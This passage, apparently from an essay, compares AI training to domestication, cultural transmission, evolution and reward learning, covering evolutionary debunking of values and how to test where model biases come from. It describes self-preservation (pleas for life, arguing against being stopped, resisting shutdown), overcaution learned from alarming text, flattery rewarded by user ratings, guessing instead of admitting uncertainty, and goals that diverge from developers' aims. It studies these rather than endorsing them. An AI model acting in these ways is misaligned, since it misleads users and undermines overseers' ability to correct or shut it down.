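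Boudry and Friederich also reply to the worry that commercial competition undermines this control. They point out that airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about crashes and regulators set standards. They accept that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has many more uses and even its designers don't fully understand it. They also accept that "domesticated" AI isn't necessarily safe, because people have bred dogs for fighting and armies could select AI systems for lethality. And they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be very dangerous if they ever "go feral", copying themselves and competing for computing power without human supervision.

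Domestication does seem a better comparison than blind evolution, but it is less reassuring about biases than about dominance. Breeders can select only for or against traits they notice. Boudry and Friederich mention that before modern genetics, new potato varieties often turned out to be poisonous. They also attribute the spaniel's cuteness to people's liking for floppy ears rather than to manipulation by its genes. People also like flattery, and users who gave GPT-4o's agreeable answers a thumbs-up selected for it in the same way. Airlines improved partly because crashes are widely reported, but no user can see a small bias from a single answer, so nobody selects against it. Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know" may also select for guessing.

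### Drives and their traces in text

Zador and LeCun are right that language models have no evolutionary past, but the people who wrote the training data do. Fear, jealousy and ambition shaped what they wrote, and a model that predicts their words well must reproduce some of the effects of those emotions. It can therefore write a convincing plea for its life even if nothing in it resembles a fear of death.

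A drive such as hunger affects more than what people say. It builds up over hours, distracts them from other interests, makes them take risks and fades after a meal. In a novel, one character may dread death while another welcomes it, and a model trained on the novel can continue either character's speech. We would want to see a tendency that persisted when the character changed, and that shaped the model's behaviour even when this made it worse at its task, before crediting the model with a drive of its own.

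Text seems to record the effects of some human drives much better than others. In the word vectors that Caliskan and colleagues tested, insects were closer than flowers to unpleasant words. The program that produced the vectors has no experience of insects, so it must have learned the association from people's writing. (People's dislike of insects may have evolved or may itself be cultural.) By contrast, GPT-4o showed little loss aversion in Yechiam and Tarabeih's tests unless the prompt reported that people are loss-averse. People express a dislike of insects in the adjectives they choose, but they show a reluctance to accept fair bets mainly through their actions, and much of what they do is never written down.

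Culture also filters what the drives produce. Boudry and Friederich note that superstitions and fads can spread by mindless copying even when they harm the people who copy them. Alarming stories may likewise spread further than dull ones, so a corpus could describe more danger than its writers met in life. A model trained on it could be overcautious even if it had no fear and most of the writers were not overcautious themselves.

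Later training could make a reaction copied from the corpus more persistent. For example, a model might learn from fiction to argue with anyone who tries to stop it. If arguing sometimes let it finish a task and earn a reward, the reward would sustain the habit.

If text also carries evolved values, developers have to decide whether to pass them on. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) approaches this through a philosophical argument called evolutionary debunking. It adapts an example about a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. If you found out that you had taken the pill, your belief might still be true (one species does grow wild there), but you would no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to the debunking argument, natural selection affected many human values in the same way. It favoured whatever helped people to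 reproduce rather than whatever was morally true, so on this argument the values it shaped lack justification.

Philosophers disagree about whether the argument works and how many values it undermines. Some apply it only to particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the habit of favouring one's own species. Dale and Saad argue that it matters for AI even if it fails, because a capable system might encounter the argument, accept it and change its values. If it succeeds, training AI to satisfy human preferences could preserve a mistake. Dale and Saad imagine that people are prejudiced against digital minds because their ancestors only had reason to cooperate with other humans. A system faithful to human preferences would inherit that prejudice.

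The usual training methods do not easily teach a model to handle debunking arguments well. A model that imitates people will do this only as well as the people it imitates, and experts disagree about such arguments. Training on human ratings has the same weakness, since few ordinary adults could assess a debunking argument reliably, despite receiving plenty of feedback during their lives. Training a model to act on these arguments is also risky. A model that learns to reject prejudice against outsiders might also reject the special concern that people have for friends and family, which Dale and Saad think may well be justified.

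They therefore prefer systems that change their values too little rather than too much, and that ask a human overseer before taking any high-stakes action. They also suggest a "parliament" of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. Their toy example uses three instances of GPT-4, fine-tuned to hold different moral views. These may not be diverse enough, since versions of one model are likely to share errors that changing their moral views would not remove.

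Biases of judgement are easier to debunk than values. If selection made people overestimate the risk of meeting a snake, we can check their estimates against a count of snakes. No similar check exists for whether people should care more about their own children than about strangers. A developer who removes "evolved bias" from a model can therefore show that its estimates of risk have improved, but not that its values have.

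### Which comparison fits which error

Culture is the most useful comparison for biases of judgement that resemble people's. A child can learn to distrust strangers from its parents without repeating the evolutionary history of that distrust, and a model can do the same from text. If this comparison is right, a model's biases should depend on its training text. Two models of the same design, trained on writing from communities that treat losses differently, should differ in the same direction as the communities. If both models showed the same bias anyway, it would more likely come from their design or the way they were trained.

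The brain's reward circuitry is a better model for errors that grow during reinforcement learning, such as flattery. Changing the reward should alter these errors even when the corpus stays the same. Pope also prefers learning within a lifetime to evolution as a guide to an AI system's values, although he adds that being more informative than evolution is a very low bar. People come to love particular places and kinds of work because they were there, or doing that work, when something felt good. If trained systems acquire goals in a similar way, two copies given the same reward but different experiences should end up with different goals. The CoinRun results fit this prediction, since placing the coin at random in a few levels changed what the agents pursued even though the reward stayed the same.

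The comparison with evolution is mainly useful for thinking about goals, mostly as a warning that success in training does not show what a system will pursue elsewhere. The strongest evidence for the comparison would be a system that could explain exactly what its developers wanted and was able to do it, but skilfully pursued something else that had only coincided with it in training. Humans relate to reproductive fitness in this way, since biologists understand it and still use contraception. The CoinRun agent is not an example, because it had no understanding of what its developers wanted. If capable models that understood their developers' aims reliably acted on them in unfamiliar situations, the comparison with evolution would have been misleading.

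Resistance to being switched off could come from any of these sources, and experiments could help tell them apart. If a model copied the behaviour from fiction, the resistance should vary with the character the model is playing, and be weaker in models trained without such stories. If a model resists only to finish a task, it should stop resisting when the task is done. Resistance that persisted through all these changes would look much more like an instinct, and the rewards used in training would be the first place to look for its cause.
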